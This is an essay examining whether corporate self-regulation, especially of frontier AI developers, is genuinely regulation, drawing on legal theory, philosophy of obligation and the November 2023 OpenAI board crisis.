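# Whether Corporate Self-Regulation Is Regulation

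## The argument that self-regulation is not regulation

Corporate self-regulation means companies making rules for their own conduct, in place of government rules or alongside them. It takes two forms. In firm-level self-regulation, a single company sets rules for itself, as when a clothing company adopts a code of conduct. In industry self-regulation, a body of firms makes rules for its members and applies them. Professional associations have long done this for lawyers and dentists, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does it for American stockbrokers. The subject has come up again with artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most powerful AI systems wrote many of the rules for releasing them.

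Some critics hold that the term "self-regulation" contradicts itself. They argue that regulation is what the law makes people do, so a rule that a company writes for itself and can drop at will is only a promise. Even people who favour self-regulation can see the apparent contradiction. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, recommended self-regulation for AI in 2026 but conceded in the same article that it "may sound like an oxymoron".

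### Some terms

A promise is a statement that commits someone to do something and gives other people a reason to count on it. A rule is a standard for a whole class of cases. For example, "no model is released before its tests are finished" applies to every model, including those not yet built. Promises and rules can overlap, since a company can promise to follow a rule. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or expulsion from a club.

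In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), the law professor Cary Coglianese divides regulation into four parts: a command, a regulator who sets or applies it, a regulated party who has to follow it, and consequences, which may be penalties or rewards. Government agencies are the usual regulators, but Coglianese also counts standards bodies, trade associations and "business firms themselves when they impose rules on their employees". On this view, regulation and self-regulation differ only in who the regulator is. Even this broad definition does not obviously cover a company that only announces a rule, because a rule without consequences lacks one of the four parts.

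A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Lawmakers tend to identify these companies by computing power. Staff of the California State Assembly, for example, described them as those who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish such frameworks. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. This promise is a voluntary commitment because no law required the companies to make it. OpenAI has made another, to work on common standards with rival developers "with or without government support".

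### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the critics' reasoning has four steps.

1. Regulation is conduct that the law requires, on pain of punishment by a public authority.
2. The law does not require what a firm imposes on itself.
3. So what a firm imposes on itself is not regulation.
4. Without the law, all that remains is the firm's word that it will behave in a certain way, and that is only a promise.

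Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and official usage gives step 1 some support. *Executive Order 12866*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States to the presidential order on federal rulemaking, defines a regulation as an agency statement that "the agency intends to have the force and effect of law". The OSCE, the European security organisation, likewise placed regulation "in the original sense" under the rule of the state. However, the American definition only determines which documents an agency must send for review, so it does not need to describe regulation in general.

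The glossary in the OECD's *Better regulation* also starts from government, then includes the rules of self-regulatory bodies "to whom governments have delegated regulatory powers". So a definition can centre on the state and still include some self-regulation. Scholars disagree considerably about what "regulation" means. In *Decentring Regulation*, the legal scholar Black (2001) described "definitional chaos" as almost an occupational hazard of the field. Whether regulation has to be law is a separate question, and we can grant the critics step 1 for now.

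Step 2 is true of a policy that a firm adopts unprompted, but false where a statute orders a firm to write rules and obey them. Such statutes now exist for AI developers.

Step 4 is the weak one because it assumes that any rule that is not law is only a promise. A chess club's rule against cheating is not law, but it is more than a promise, because other people can judge a member who breaks it and expel them. If such rules exist, the critics cannot infer that a company's rule is only a promise from the fact that it is not law. They would also have to show that nobody else can judge the company and penalize it for breaking the rule, which they could often do.

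### Three charges

Complaints about self-regulation tend to combine separate claims. The PYMNTS headline *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* could mean that the term "self-regulation" makes no sense, that it is a flattering name for doing nothing, or that companies do not follow their own rules. Different evidence bears on each claim.

The first charge is that "self-regulation" is contradictory, meaning that nothing could possibly fit the phrase, as with "married bachelor". This depends only on what the words mean, so studies of corporate behaviour are irrelevant, and one coherent case would refute the charge. Steps 1 to 3 conclude that self-regulation is not a kind of regulation, but that does not make the phrase contradictory. Many compound names work the same way; a toy gun is not a gun, and nobody finds "toy gun" contradictory. To show a contradiction,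 the critics must also claim that "self-regulation" is supposed to name regulation in the full legal sense, which many people who use the phrase would deny.

That reply does not answer the charge that the phrase is misleading. People who make this charge can accept that self-regulation exists and still object that the word "regulation" leads people to expect an independent check that may not be there. Whether they are right depends on how people use the phrase and what their listeners conclude from it. Usage is clearly inconsistent. Black found that Britain's National Consumer Council had applied the label to large amounts of delegated legislation because practitioners had been consulted about it, while a Canadian government guide insisted that "there is nothing voluntary about self regulation", referring to the powers that the state gives to professions. *The Possibilities and Limits of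 Self-regulation*, a chapter about the internet, complains that the internet community had "misunderstood and misapplied" a term that traditionally means an industry regulating itself.

Black also suspects that the name makes the practice look easier than it is. The hard part of regulating is changing someone else's behavior, and the word "self" suggests that no one else is involved and that the will to behave well is enough. But Black notes that people often take a government's reliance on self-regulation as a sign that it isn't serious about the issue. If people are already that skeptical, the name may not mislead many of them.

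Critics also charge that self-regulation does not work, and this charge depends on records of what companies did. In *Self-Regulation and the Media*, Campbell (1999) reviewed American self-regulation in broadcasting, news, films, comic books, video games, alcohol advertising and advertising to children. Campbell concluded that self-regulation "rarely lives up to the claims made for it", though it had sometimes been useful as a supplement to government regulation. Its success seemed to depend on the industry's incentives and structure, the government's own ability to regulate, measurable standards and public participation.

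Writers on AI often make this third charge in language that sounds like the first. Days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, called meaningful self-regulation "a chimera", a thing that cannot exist. But the reasons they give are claims about how firms behave. They argue that the scientific and financial pressure to push ahead is too great, and that AI companies have no credible way to commit to moving slowly. A developer that kept a costly safety rule for ten years would be evidence against those claims, but would have no bearing on whether the phrase "self-regulation" is contradictory.

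The first and third charges are hard to reconcile. If self-regulation were impossible by definition, Campbell would have had nothing to examine, and nobody could say that it had failed in the comic book trade. Failure also does not show that a rule was never regulation. A speed limit that the police ignore is still a regulation, though a bad one.

### Two senses of "self"

Much of the argument's strength depends on who the "self" is. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an entry in an encyclopedia of law and economics, distinguished two senses of the term. In the literal sense, which psychologists use, self-regulation means acting on one's own volition and not in response to an external constraint. The standards that managers set for their own firm fit this sense. For lawyers, Ogus wrote, the term connotes "some degree of collective constraint" that does not come directly from government and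 that produces results individual firms in a market would not reach by themselves. Lawyers normally also expect a fairly well established set of rules.

The argument does well against self-regulation in the literal sense. Step 2 holds because, by definition, there is no external constraint. Step 4 is at least close to true, since no outsider is there to judge or penalise the firm.

Self-regulation in the legal sense includes an external constraint by definition, so the argument against it is much weaker. A stockbroker who breaks a FINRA rule can face a fine or a permanent bar from the trade. The "self" that regulates is the trade as a whole, so to an individual broker FINRA is simply a regulator. Membership is compulsory, and a federal agency supervises the rules. Such a scheme may even meet the critics' own definition in step 1.

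Between these cases lies a good deal of other ground, which Ogus mapped on two scales. One is autonomy from government. It runs from rules private to a firm or group, through bodies on which representatives of the public have a voice, to rules that a minister or public authority approves. The other scale is legal force, with four positions:

- binding rules, with sanctions in public or private law;
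- codes that apply unless the accused can show that some other course met the regulatory goal satisfactorily;
- norms that a group upholds by non-legal means such as ostracism;
- standards that are purely voluntary.

The argument fits the last position. It fails at step 2 when applied to binding rules. When applied to ostracism, it passes step 2 but fails at step 4, for the same reason as in the chess club example.

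Both senses are in use in the AI debate, sometimes in the same piece. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) rejects self-regulation by a single firm and recommends regulation by a collective body. Thomas thinks that a lab which spends more on safety releases later and loses customers to its rivals. In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, BBB National Programs (2026) draws a similar line between voluntary cooperation and independent industry self-regulation, which in its view needs standards, transparency and independent evaluation. The difference is real, although BBB National Programs runs industry schemes and so has an interest in keeping the two apart.

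Critics do not always separate the claim that self-regulation is ineffective from the claim that it is not regulation. In an article on proposals for a "FINRA for AI", Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Nader Henein's view that "most tech vendors don't have the capacity to self-regulate". That may well be true, but it is a point about individual vendors, and a body with power over them is proposed as a remedy for that incapacity. The same article reports a more damaging criticism from SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises securities litigators. SLCG looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted" and found that FINRA had labelled none, though SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's complaint is that a real regulator was too lenient, which concerns its effectiveness rather than the meaning of "regulation".

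### An invented release rule

Suppose that a frontier AI developer tests each new model for a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer announces that it will not release a model that shows this ability in testing until a named safeguard is in place, for example a filter that blocks requests for this kind of help.

Who wrote the rule? The developer did, and it also chose the test, the pass mark and the safeguard.

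The developer can also change its self-imposed rules whenever it likes. The AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) allow a company's approach to evolve and call for public updates that include the reasons. Thomas reports, for example, that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models, and quotes the company as saying it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead.

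Nothing in the rule gives anyone the power to punish a breach. The developer's board could dismiss the people responsible, and customers could leave. A consumer-protection agency might treat the announcement as a deception if it was false, but it would be punishing the developer for misleading the public rather than for the release.

The release rule is at the far end of both of Ogus's scales, since it is private to one firm and purely voluntary. The critics made their argument for cases like this. Ogus thought that internal standards of this kind can work without the law behind them if suppliers compete, buyers know enough to judge quality, and nobody outside the sale gets hurt. The developer cannot use that defence, because the release rule exists to protect people outside the sale.

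Thomas imagines a case in which the required conduct is nearly the same but the answers differ. A lab's model scores above a set threshold on an industry body's test for biological risk, so the lab must submit further safety results before release. If those results are inadequate, it must reduce the danger or hold the model back. The industry body wrote this rule with a federal agency's approval, and the lab cannot drop it on its own. If the lab releases the model anyway, the body can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. California law already provides a third set of answers. It lets large frontier developers write their own frameworks but requires them to have one, publish it and put it into practice.

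## Whether regulation has to be law

The critics first claim that regulation is conduct the law requires, on pain of punishment by a public authority. This legal definition could be a stipulation, which announces how the critics will use the word, as a statute's list of definitions does. A stipulation cannot be false, but it binds only the people who accept it. The definition could instead be a report, true or false, of what the word already means to people who write about regulation. The charge that "self-regulation" is contradictory depends on such a report being true, because a phrase contradicts itself only if its words clash in the senses that speakers give them.

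### Conduct and control

The wording of the legal definition is flawed because it equates regulation with the conduct that law compels, though critics can fix it. Compelled conduct is the result of successful regulation. When a driver stops at a red light, the law requires the stop, but the regulation is the traffic rule, or the work of making and enforcing it. Orbach's *What is Regulation?*, an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes the leading American law dictionary, which defines regulation as "the act or process of controlling by rule or restriction".

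The slip makes the contradiction look easier to prove than it is. If regulation were compelled conduct, self-regulation would be conduct that is both compelled and freely chosen, which does sound impossible. If regulation is an act of control, self-regulation only means that the controller and the controlled are in some sense the same. That is puzzling and may also be impossible, but someone would have to argue that it is.

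Black found that scholars use "regulation" to mean a kind of legal instrument, an activity or an outcome. Those who mean an outcome tend to mean the result of many people and institutions influencing one another. This can happen without any law, so their usage doesn't support critics who say regulation has to be law.

In a better version of the premise, regulating means requiring conduct by law and punishing those who do not comply. Regulation then has to come from law and has to compel compliance. Some definitions in the literature include only one of these requirements.

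### What the definitions let in

Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, take the three textbook definitions of regulation from a 1998 reader by Baldwin, Scott and Hood. The narrowest, which we can call the rules definition, is that to regulate is to issue an authoritative set of rules, along with some way of monitoring and promoting compliance. Writers who use it usually assume that a government agency makes the rules, which brings it close to the critics' premise. It excludes taxes and subsidies, and also statutes that nobody monitors, which the critics would presumably count as regulation.

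However, the wording does not contain the assumption about government. Koop and Lodge point out that Baldwin, Scott and Hood never exclude self-regulation from the rules definition. Black (2002) adds in *Critical Reflections on Regulation* that a later textbook by Baldwin and Cave expressly includes rules that non-governmental bodies make, monitor and enforce.

The next definition covers "all the efforts of state agencies to steer the economy". Only the state can regulate in this sense, so purely private self-regulation doesn't count. But regulation no longer has to involve compulsion. A government that subsidises home insulation is steering the economy, even though it doesn't punish householders who leave their lofts uninsulated. A British government task force used much the same definition, counting as regulation any government measure intended to change people's behaviour, including taxes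 and subsidies.

The broadest textbook definition covers "all mechanisms of social control", whether or not they are intended or involve the state. Some scholars who use the word this way have written that culture regulates telecommunications officials, and that credit-rating agencies regulate governments by grading their bonds. Black complains that such a definition sets no boundary between regulation and other influences. Defenders of self-regulation also gain little from it, because if gossip counts as regulation, even a company with no rules at all is regulated.

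Individual scholars and official bodies have tried to write better definitions. The sociologist Philip Selznick wrote in 1985 that regulation is "sustained and focused control" by a public agency over activities that the community values. Selznick agrees with the critics that the regulator must be public, but his requirement that the community value the activity is a problem for their legal definition. The ban on murder meets the legal definition because the law forbids murder and punishes murderers. But no community values murder, and Koop and Lodge note that Selznick's wording leaves out most criminal law enforcement for this reason. The political scientist Barry Mitnick similarly argued that a regulated activity is worthwhile in itself, so it needs protection as well as control. If Selznick and Mitnick are right, the legal definition is too broad as well as too narrow.

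A 1995 recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives critics some of their best official support. As Black reports, it defined regulation as "the full range of legal instruments" by which governing institutions impose obligations or constraints on private behaviour. A trade association's code falls outside this definition unless a government has adopted it. But the definition does not require anyone to monitor or enforce the instruments. Its examples range from constitutions to "some forms of administrative guidance", and guidance often advises people rather than orders them.

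Of the definitions that still limit what counts as regulation, Black's is the least tied to the state. She starts with the intentional activity of trying to control, order or influence other people. This removes the tie to government and excludes markets and customs, which have no intentions. But it would include a single advertisement, so Black also requires a sustained attempt with some outcome in view. She then borrows from cybernetics, the study of control systems, the idea that any such system must set a standard, gather information about current conditions and change behaviour to match the standard, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a room.

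Black therefore defines regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others", guided by set standards or aims and intended to produce a roughly specified result. The attempt may involve the three cybernetic tasks but does not have to, and it does not have to succeed. This broad definition covers a government agency, FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, and the Forest Stewardship Council, an independent organisation that certifies timber. It is less clear whether it covers a company that makes rules for itself, because the definition requires an attempt to alter the behaviour of "others". That difficulty comes from the "self" in self-regulation, so it would remain even if everyone agreed that regulation need not be law.

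Black leaves the state out for a practical reason. Much of the control that people live under comes from bodies other than governments, and she thinks scholars who tie regulation to the state will find it hard to understand this control or even to notice it. In *Regulation*, a chapter for a handbook of constitutional theory, Black (2025) still works with "decentred or polycentric regulation" and uses it to look at constitutions as devices for regulating the regulators.

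Orbach, by contrast, defines regulation as government intervention in the private domain, or a legal rule that implements it, and he defines such a rule as "a binding legal norm created by a state organ". He also thinks people intuitively understand the word this way. This is his observation, not a survey result, but it seems plausible, and it suggests that everyday usage may be closer to the critics' view than scholarly usage is. But Orbach doesn't limit regulation to compulsion. His examples include roads, public libraries and relief for disaster victims, none of which restricts anyone.

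### Ways of defining a word

Regulation has many definitions, and Black distinguishes three kinds.

A functional definition identifies regulation by what it does for society, such as controlling economic activity. Under this definition, rules count as regulation only if they succeed in performing that function, so we would have to measure their results before we knew what to call them. A critic could then argue that self-regulation is not regulation because it does not work, but the same reasoning would exclude a speed limit that the police do not enforce. Black prefers to say that ineffective regulation is still regulation.

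An essentialist definition lists the features that a thing must have to count. The critics' premise and Black's own definition are both of this kind. Black gives the example of someone who defines regulation as the organised enforcement of norms by the state over economic life. Someone else might require only the organised enforcement of norms, and treat who enforces them as an empirical question. Both definitions are coherent, but only the second lets a researcher investigate whether a private body regulates, because the first excludes private bodies whatever the evidence.

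A conventionalist definition reports how some community uses the word. The charge of contradiction depends on this kind of definition, which is the least tidy. Black mapped how English-speaking academics and policymakers talk about regulation, and found that the things said to regulate included markets, language and technologies such as statistics. She considered whether regulation might be a "cluster concept", meaning that a thing qualifies if it has enough of the usual features, no single one of which is essential. Law would then be one feature among several. Black thought this form of definition would win support most easily, though the cluster would be "an extremely cluttered one".

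### How the most-cited articles use the word

Black's map showed that scholars use "regulation" in many ways, but not how common each use is. To count how often each use occurs, Koop and Lodge chose six disciplines in which regulation is a central concern: business, economics, law, political science, public administration and sociology. From a large index of social science journals, they took each discipline's 20 most-cited articles published between 1970 and mid-2014 with "regulation" or a related word in the title. They ranked articles by average citations per year, because total citations would have favoured older ones.

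The six lists of 20 held only 109 different articles, because some journals belong to more than one discipline. Eight of these, all from business journals, were about "emotion regulation", the process by which people steer their own behaviour towards their own goals. Koop and Lodge were studying relations between people and organisations, so they dropped these eight, which left 101. From the start, therefore, their study largely excluded self-regulation in Ogus's literal sense.

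Koop and Lodge each read every article and answered sixteen questions about it, such as whether it associated regulation with private regulators. The possible answers were that the article excluded the element, included it or did neither. Where their answers differed, they discussed the article and agreed on one. They had to infer most of the answers from the examples that the articles discussed, since only 14% of the articles defined regulation at all. The results that bear most on the critics' premise are these:

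| Element of regulation | Excluded | Left open | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulators | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Private regulators | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Binding standards | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Non-binding standards | 0% | 59% | 41% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| Penalties for breach or rewards for compliance | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Influence that nobody intended | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| A regulator separate from the regulated party | 1% | 98% | 1% |

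The critics' premise is that regulation is always public and binding, and none of the 101 articles in the table took that position. Nearly every article did consider public regulators and binding standards, and only about a third mentioned private regulators, but this suggests at most that regulation is usually public and binding. The table gives even less support for treating punishment as a defining feature, since two in five articles either left it open or ruled it out, and the 60% that included it may have had rewards in mind.

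"Left open" is weak evidence in either direction. Someone writing about drug approval has no particular reason to say whether a trade association could regulate too. The agreement score that Koop and Lodge calculated for each element needs the same caution. It is the share of articles giving the most common answer minus half the share giving any other answer. For private regulators that is 65% minus half of 35%, or about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The need for a separate regulator scores 0.97 because all but two articles left the question open, not because they agreed on an answer. One of the two, on managers who regulate their own performance, allowed the regulator and the regulated party to be the same, and the other required them to be separate.

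A determined critic could also say that the 35% begs the question. Koop and Lodge searched for titles containing "regulation", so they also caught articles on "self-regulation". The most-cited business article was King and Lenox's *Industry self-regulation without sanctions*, about a safety programme run by the chemical industry. Counting such an article as evidence that private bodies regulate assumes that self-regulation is a kind of regulation, which critics deny.

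The objection has some force, but it does not overturn the finding. Other titles in the sample use "regulation", without "self", for what private bodies do. Bartley wrote about "the rise of private regulation" in clothing and forestry, O'Rourke about "outsourcing regulation" to non-governmental systems of labour standards, and Scott about "private regulation of the public sector", in which private bodies oversee the state. They apparently saw nothing odd in calling these arrangements regulation.

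Usage differs between disciplines more than Koop and Lodge's summary suggests. Private regulators appear in 80% of the sociology articles but only 15% of those in public administration. A critic trained in public administration might therefore honestly report that regulation means government, which a sociologist might find strange. Koop and Lodge still conclude that the field shares one conception of regulation, because the same typical case appears in all six disciplines.

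Koop and Lodge state this conception in two forms. The minimal definition, "the intentional intervention in the activities of a target population", includes only what an intervention must have to count as regulation. It covers private regulators and advisory standards but excludes accidents and unplanned social pressure. They admit it is so broad that regulation becomes hard to distinguish from policy in general.

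The other form adds a prototype, meaning the case that best represents a category. Most people asked to picture a bird think of something like a robin, though they know that a penguin is also a bird. According to Koop and Lodge, the prototype of regulation is a public body intervening directly in the economic activities of private firms, with binding standards, monitoring and sanctions. Other cases share the minimal core and some of the remaining features. A trade association that inspects and fines its members differs from the prototype mainly in being private, while an advisory code that nobody checks is much further from it.

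The legal definition describes this prototype fairly well. But if critics offer it as an account of how people use the word "regulation", it wrongly requires every case to have the features of the typical one, which is like defining birds as animals that fly.

The sample contains only journal articles in English, stops in 2014, and shows how researchers write rather than how voters or company directors talk. Despite these limits, it is much better evidence about usage than anyone's intuition, including the critics'.

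### What "legally compelled" means

The phrase "the law requires, on pain of punishment" combines two ideas, a duty and a threat, and legal philosophers have long argued about how they are connected.

The view that a legal duty is a kind of threat goes back to the English jurist John Austin. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he described law in the strict sense as "law set by political superiors to political inferiors" and held that laws are a kind of command. A Pomona College handout (2022) reproduces a passage in which he gives a command three parts: someone wishes another person to do something or refrain from it, some evil will follow "in case the latter comply not with the wish", and the first person makes the wish known. For Austin, command, duty and sanction always come together, so there is no duty where nobody threatens a penalty. He also denied that a reward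 could be a sanction.

The critics' premise sounds like Austin's theory applied to companies. If a duty consists of a threat, then a company that faces no penalty for dropping its safety rule has no duty to keep it, and the rule only states what the company would like to do.

But in Austin's account, any rational being, not just a state, can command another if it can make disobedience unpleasant. When a company orders its engineers to finish certain tests before a release, and will dismiss anyone who skips them, it is commanding them in Austin's sense. The order is not law, because an employer is not a political superior. So even on the theory that suits the critics best, a rule can impose a duty without being law. The critics can fairly say that this duty falls on the engineers and does not yet bind the company.

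H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher who did most to displace Austin's theory, thought that Austin had confused being obliged to do something with having an obligation to do it. A gunman who tells a passer-by to hand over a wallet gives an order "backed by threats", as Hart calls it in *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. The passer-by is obliged to hand it over, in the sense of having no sensible alternative, but nobody would say that the passer-by has an obligation to do so, or does wrong by running away. Someone who owes tax, however, has an obligation to pay it even when there is no chance of being caught.

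Hart argued that obligations come from rules rather than threats. According to Pomona College's *Hart and Austin on obligation*, his deeper complaint was that Austin missed the "internal aspect" of rules. People who accept a rule not only predict what will happen to them if they break it but also use it as a standard, which they cite when they criticise others or admit fault. Hart also pointed out that many laws impose no duties. Some confer powers, such as the power to make a will. A will that isn't witnessed has no effect, but the person who made it has not disobeyed anyone.

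Although Hart's argument was about law and does not show that regulation can exist without law, it weakens the reason for including punishment in the definition of regulation. If an obligation can exist without a threat behind it, a company's rule may oblige people even without a state penalty. It might do so if the people it covers, and others around them, treat it as a standard and hold one another to it. Whether they do depends on the company, and a document that nobody inside the firm consults would fail both Hart's test and Austin's.

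Hart also accepted that threats matter. *Towards a Comprehensive Positivist Theory*, a paper on legal obligation, quotes his concession that the pressure behind the law, in its usual form, "may very well be said to consist in such threats". This fits Koop and Lodge's results, in which penalties are usual but not essential. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, a modern defense of Austin, argues that the objections associated with Hart have been "logically and foundationally unsound" from the start. If that is right, legal duties do depend on force, but showing that regulation has to consist of legal duties would take a further argument.

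American judges have had a related disagreement about whether compelling an activity counts as regulating it. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered whether Congress's power to regulate commerce allowed it to make people buy health insurance. As Orbach recounts, Justice Ginsburg thought that the power to regulate includes the power to compel activity. Chief Justice Roberts replied that regulating something assumes that it already exists, and four dissenting justices likewise denied that to regulate can mean ordering something to come into being. So five of the nine justices did not accept that requiring people to buy insurance was a way of regulating commerce. The case concerned one clause of the American constitution and settles little about what "regulate" means in general. Still, it is some evidence against the legal definition that judges disagreed about whether a law was regulating when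 it plainly required people to do something.

Heinzerling (2021) argues in *What Is Regulation?* that the preoccupation with compulsion distorts the politics of regulation. She thinks critics of government fixate on the directly coercive power of agencies and overlook the many other ways people control one another. Her essay is about liberty, but it is also relevant to critics of self-regulation, who want more state control of companies but also assume that only state coercion counts.

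### Where the premise stands

The premise is sound as a stipulation. A lawyer advising a company on what a court could make it do needs to separate law from everything else, and "regulation" is a reasonable word for the legal part. The premise is also close to the central case, since most scholars who write about regulation have in mind a public body with binding rules. But it is too narrow as a description of how scholars use the word, because a substantial minority apply it to private regulators and non-binding standards, and none of the leading articles rules these out.

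Critics can keep the stipulation, but their conclusion that self-regulation is not regulation then means only that it is not regulation in the sense they have chosen. Someone who uses Black's definition could accept that without changing their views.

Black warns against inferring more than this from a word. She observes that people sometimes call an activity "regulation" because they want it to meet the standards that apply to governments. The name suggests a comparison with the state, and the demand for accountability then seems to follow without further argument. She thinks that anyone who wants a private body to be accountable should say so and give reasons. Choosing another word, such as "governance" or "control", would only lead to the same dispute about that word.

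The warning applies to both sides. A company that calls its safety policy self-regulation may get some of the credit that people give to law, while a critic who rejects that label may seem to have shown that the policy is worthless. In both cases we would still need to know who checks whether the company follows the policy and what happens if it does not.

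## Whether a firm can be its own regulator

Critics who give up the claim that regulation has to be law can still object that regulating is something one party does to another, so a company can no more regulate itself than a landlord can rent a flat to herself. Even Black, who leaves the state out of her definition, requires an attempt to alter the behaviour of "others". If the objection succeeds, it supports the charge of contradiction better than the legal definition did, because it would apply to private regulators as well as public ones.

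### Hobbes on being bound to oneself

The best-known version comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that the sovereign, meaning whoever makes the law in a state, is not bound to obey it. His reasoning is that the sovereign can repeal any law he finds inconvenient, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes then applies the point to everyone, writing that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

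We can apply Hobbes's argument about the sovereign to the AI developer in the invented example, which wrote its own release rule. If the rule blocks a profitable model, the developer can delete the rule and release the model. If Hobbes is right, the rule did not bind the developer even in the years when it complied, because it was free to stop complying at any time.

Hobbes's argument that someone bound "to himself only" is not bound applies to a rule that a company owes to nobody else. It does not apply to a developer that signs a contract to test its models for a customer, because Hobbes thought that people who make agreements with one another are bound to keep them. Pointing out that a company contains many people is not enough to answer him, since he also says that the sovereign may be an assembly, and that an assembly is no more subject to its own laws than a king is.

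### The demand for a separate regulator

Some scholars define regulation so that the regulator must be separate from the activity it regulates. Barry Mitnick, in his 1980 book *The Political Economy of Regulation*, defined regulation as the intentional restriction of someone's choice of activity "by an entity not directly party to or involved in that activity". The economist Roger Noll also treated the regulator as an outsider to the dealings it controls.

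Under Mitnick's wording, a regulator must be someone other than the regulated party and must not take part in the regulated activity. A football referee meets both conditions. A team captain who disciplines a team-mate meets only the first, because the captain is also playing in the match.

The usual argument for an uninvolved regulator is that people go easy on themselves and their colleagues. This is a good reason to expect self-regulation to work badly, but not to deny that it is regulation, just as a captain who lets friends off is still in charge of discipline. Self-regulation is a contradiction only if "regulation" by definition requires the regulator to be separate from the regulated, and Koop and Lodge found only one leading article that required this.

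The requirement that a regulator be separate from whoever it regulates is harder to give up. People can teach or employ themselves, although these activities normally involve two people, but nobody can inherit from herself. Whether a firm can regulate itself depends on whether the same party can both set a standard and be answerable to it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to individual people.

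### Laws and promises to oneself

Immanuel Kant thought that people can give themselves laws, and must do so to act morally. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he called this autonomy, from the Greek words for "self" and "law". For Kant, someone who obeys a rule only because a king or a god commands it is following another's will, while a moral person obeys a law that comes from her own reason.

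Kant noticed the same problem as Hobbes. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that a duty to oneself looks contradictory, because whoever imposes the obligation could always cancel it. He replied that we can consider the same human being in two ways, as a rational being who can impose obligations and as a creature with impulses who has to live up to them.

Kant thought that people give themselves the moral law but can't repeal it when it is inconvenient, because reason gives everyone the same law. A company, however, chose what its release rule requires and can change it. Kant therefore shows at most that a self-given law makes sense when its author can't change it.

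Promises to oneself are closer to the company's case, because the person making one decides what it contains. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that they are not really promises. Suppose Ann owes Ben ten pounds. Ben has a right to the money, and he can let her off. If Ann could owe something to herself, she could let herself off too, but an obligation she can cancel whenever she likes is not an obligation. On Singer's view, people who say "I promised myself" are only describing a firm decision.

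Several philosophers have recently rejected this argument. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), argues that people can release themselves from obligations and that nothing paradoxical follows. Janis Schaab, in *On the Supposed Incoherence of Obligations to Oneself* (2021), questions the assumption that someone who can release herself from an obligation could never violate it. Suppose Ann promises herself a month without alcohol, then on the tenth day drinks a glass of wine at a party without thinking about it. She has broken her promise without releasing herself from it. If she had decided on the ninth day that the promise was silly, that would have been a release.

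This is a fairly good answer to Hobbes's claim that such a person was free all along. Someone with the power to cancel a rule can still break it if they haven't cancelled it. If a developer's engineers ship a model without the tests that its rule requires, they have broken the rule, even if the directors could have repealed it the day before. But the answer shows only that the rule binds weakly, because the developer can still release itself when the rule becomes expensive, which is when outsiders most need it to hold.

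### A firm is many people

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he later begs to be let go, which works because they control the ropes.

Companies can do something similar. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. If the board adopts a release rule, the chief executive cannot repeal it and could lose the job for breaking it. The managers are "others" to the board, so the arrangement satisfies Black's definition. A safety committee with a veto over releases could control managers in the same way.

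Hobbes's remark about assemblies still applies to the company as a whole. A parliament can tax its own members, but it can also abolish the tax. Similarly, a board can bind the managers, but the company remains free to change the rule. "Self-regulation" then means that one part of a company regulates another, which is no more contradictory than a city policing itself.

Directors and safety committees would not satisfy Mitnick, because they are involved in the business they oversee. In an ordinary company, the directors also answer to shareholders, who usually profit from a release. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to deal with this by giving people with no financial stake power over the board or seats on it.

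### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited profit, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board owed its duties to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and most of its members held no shares. The directors could hire and fire the chief executive, and they chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

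On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) quotes their stated reason, which was that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as the board's chair, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did.

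Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

The next day OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them all of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many of the signatories had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

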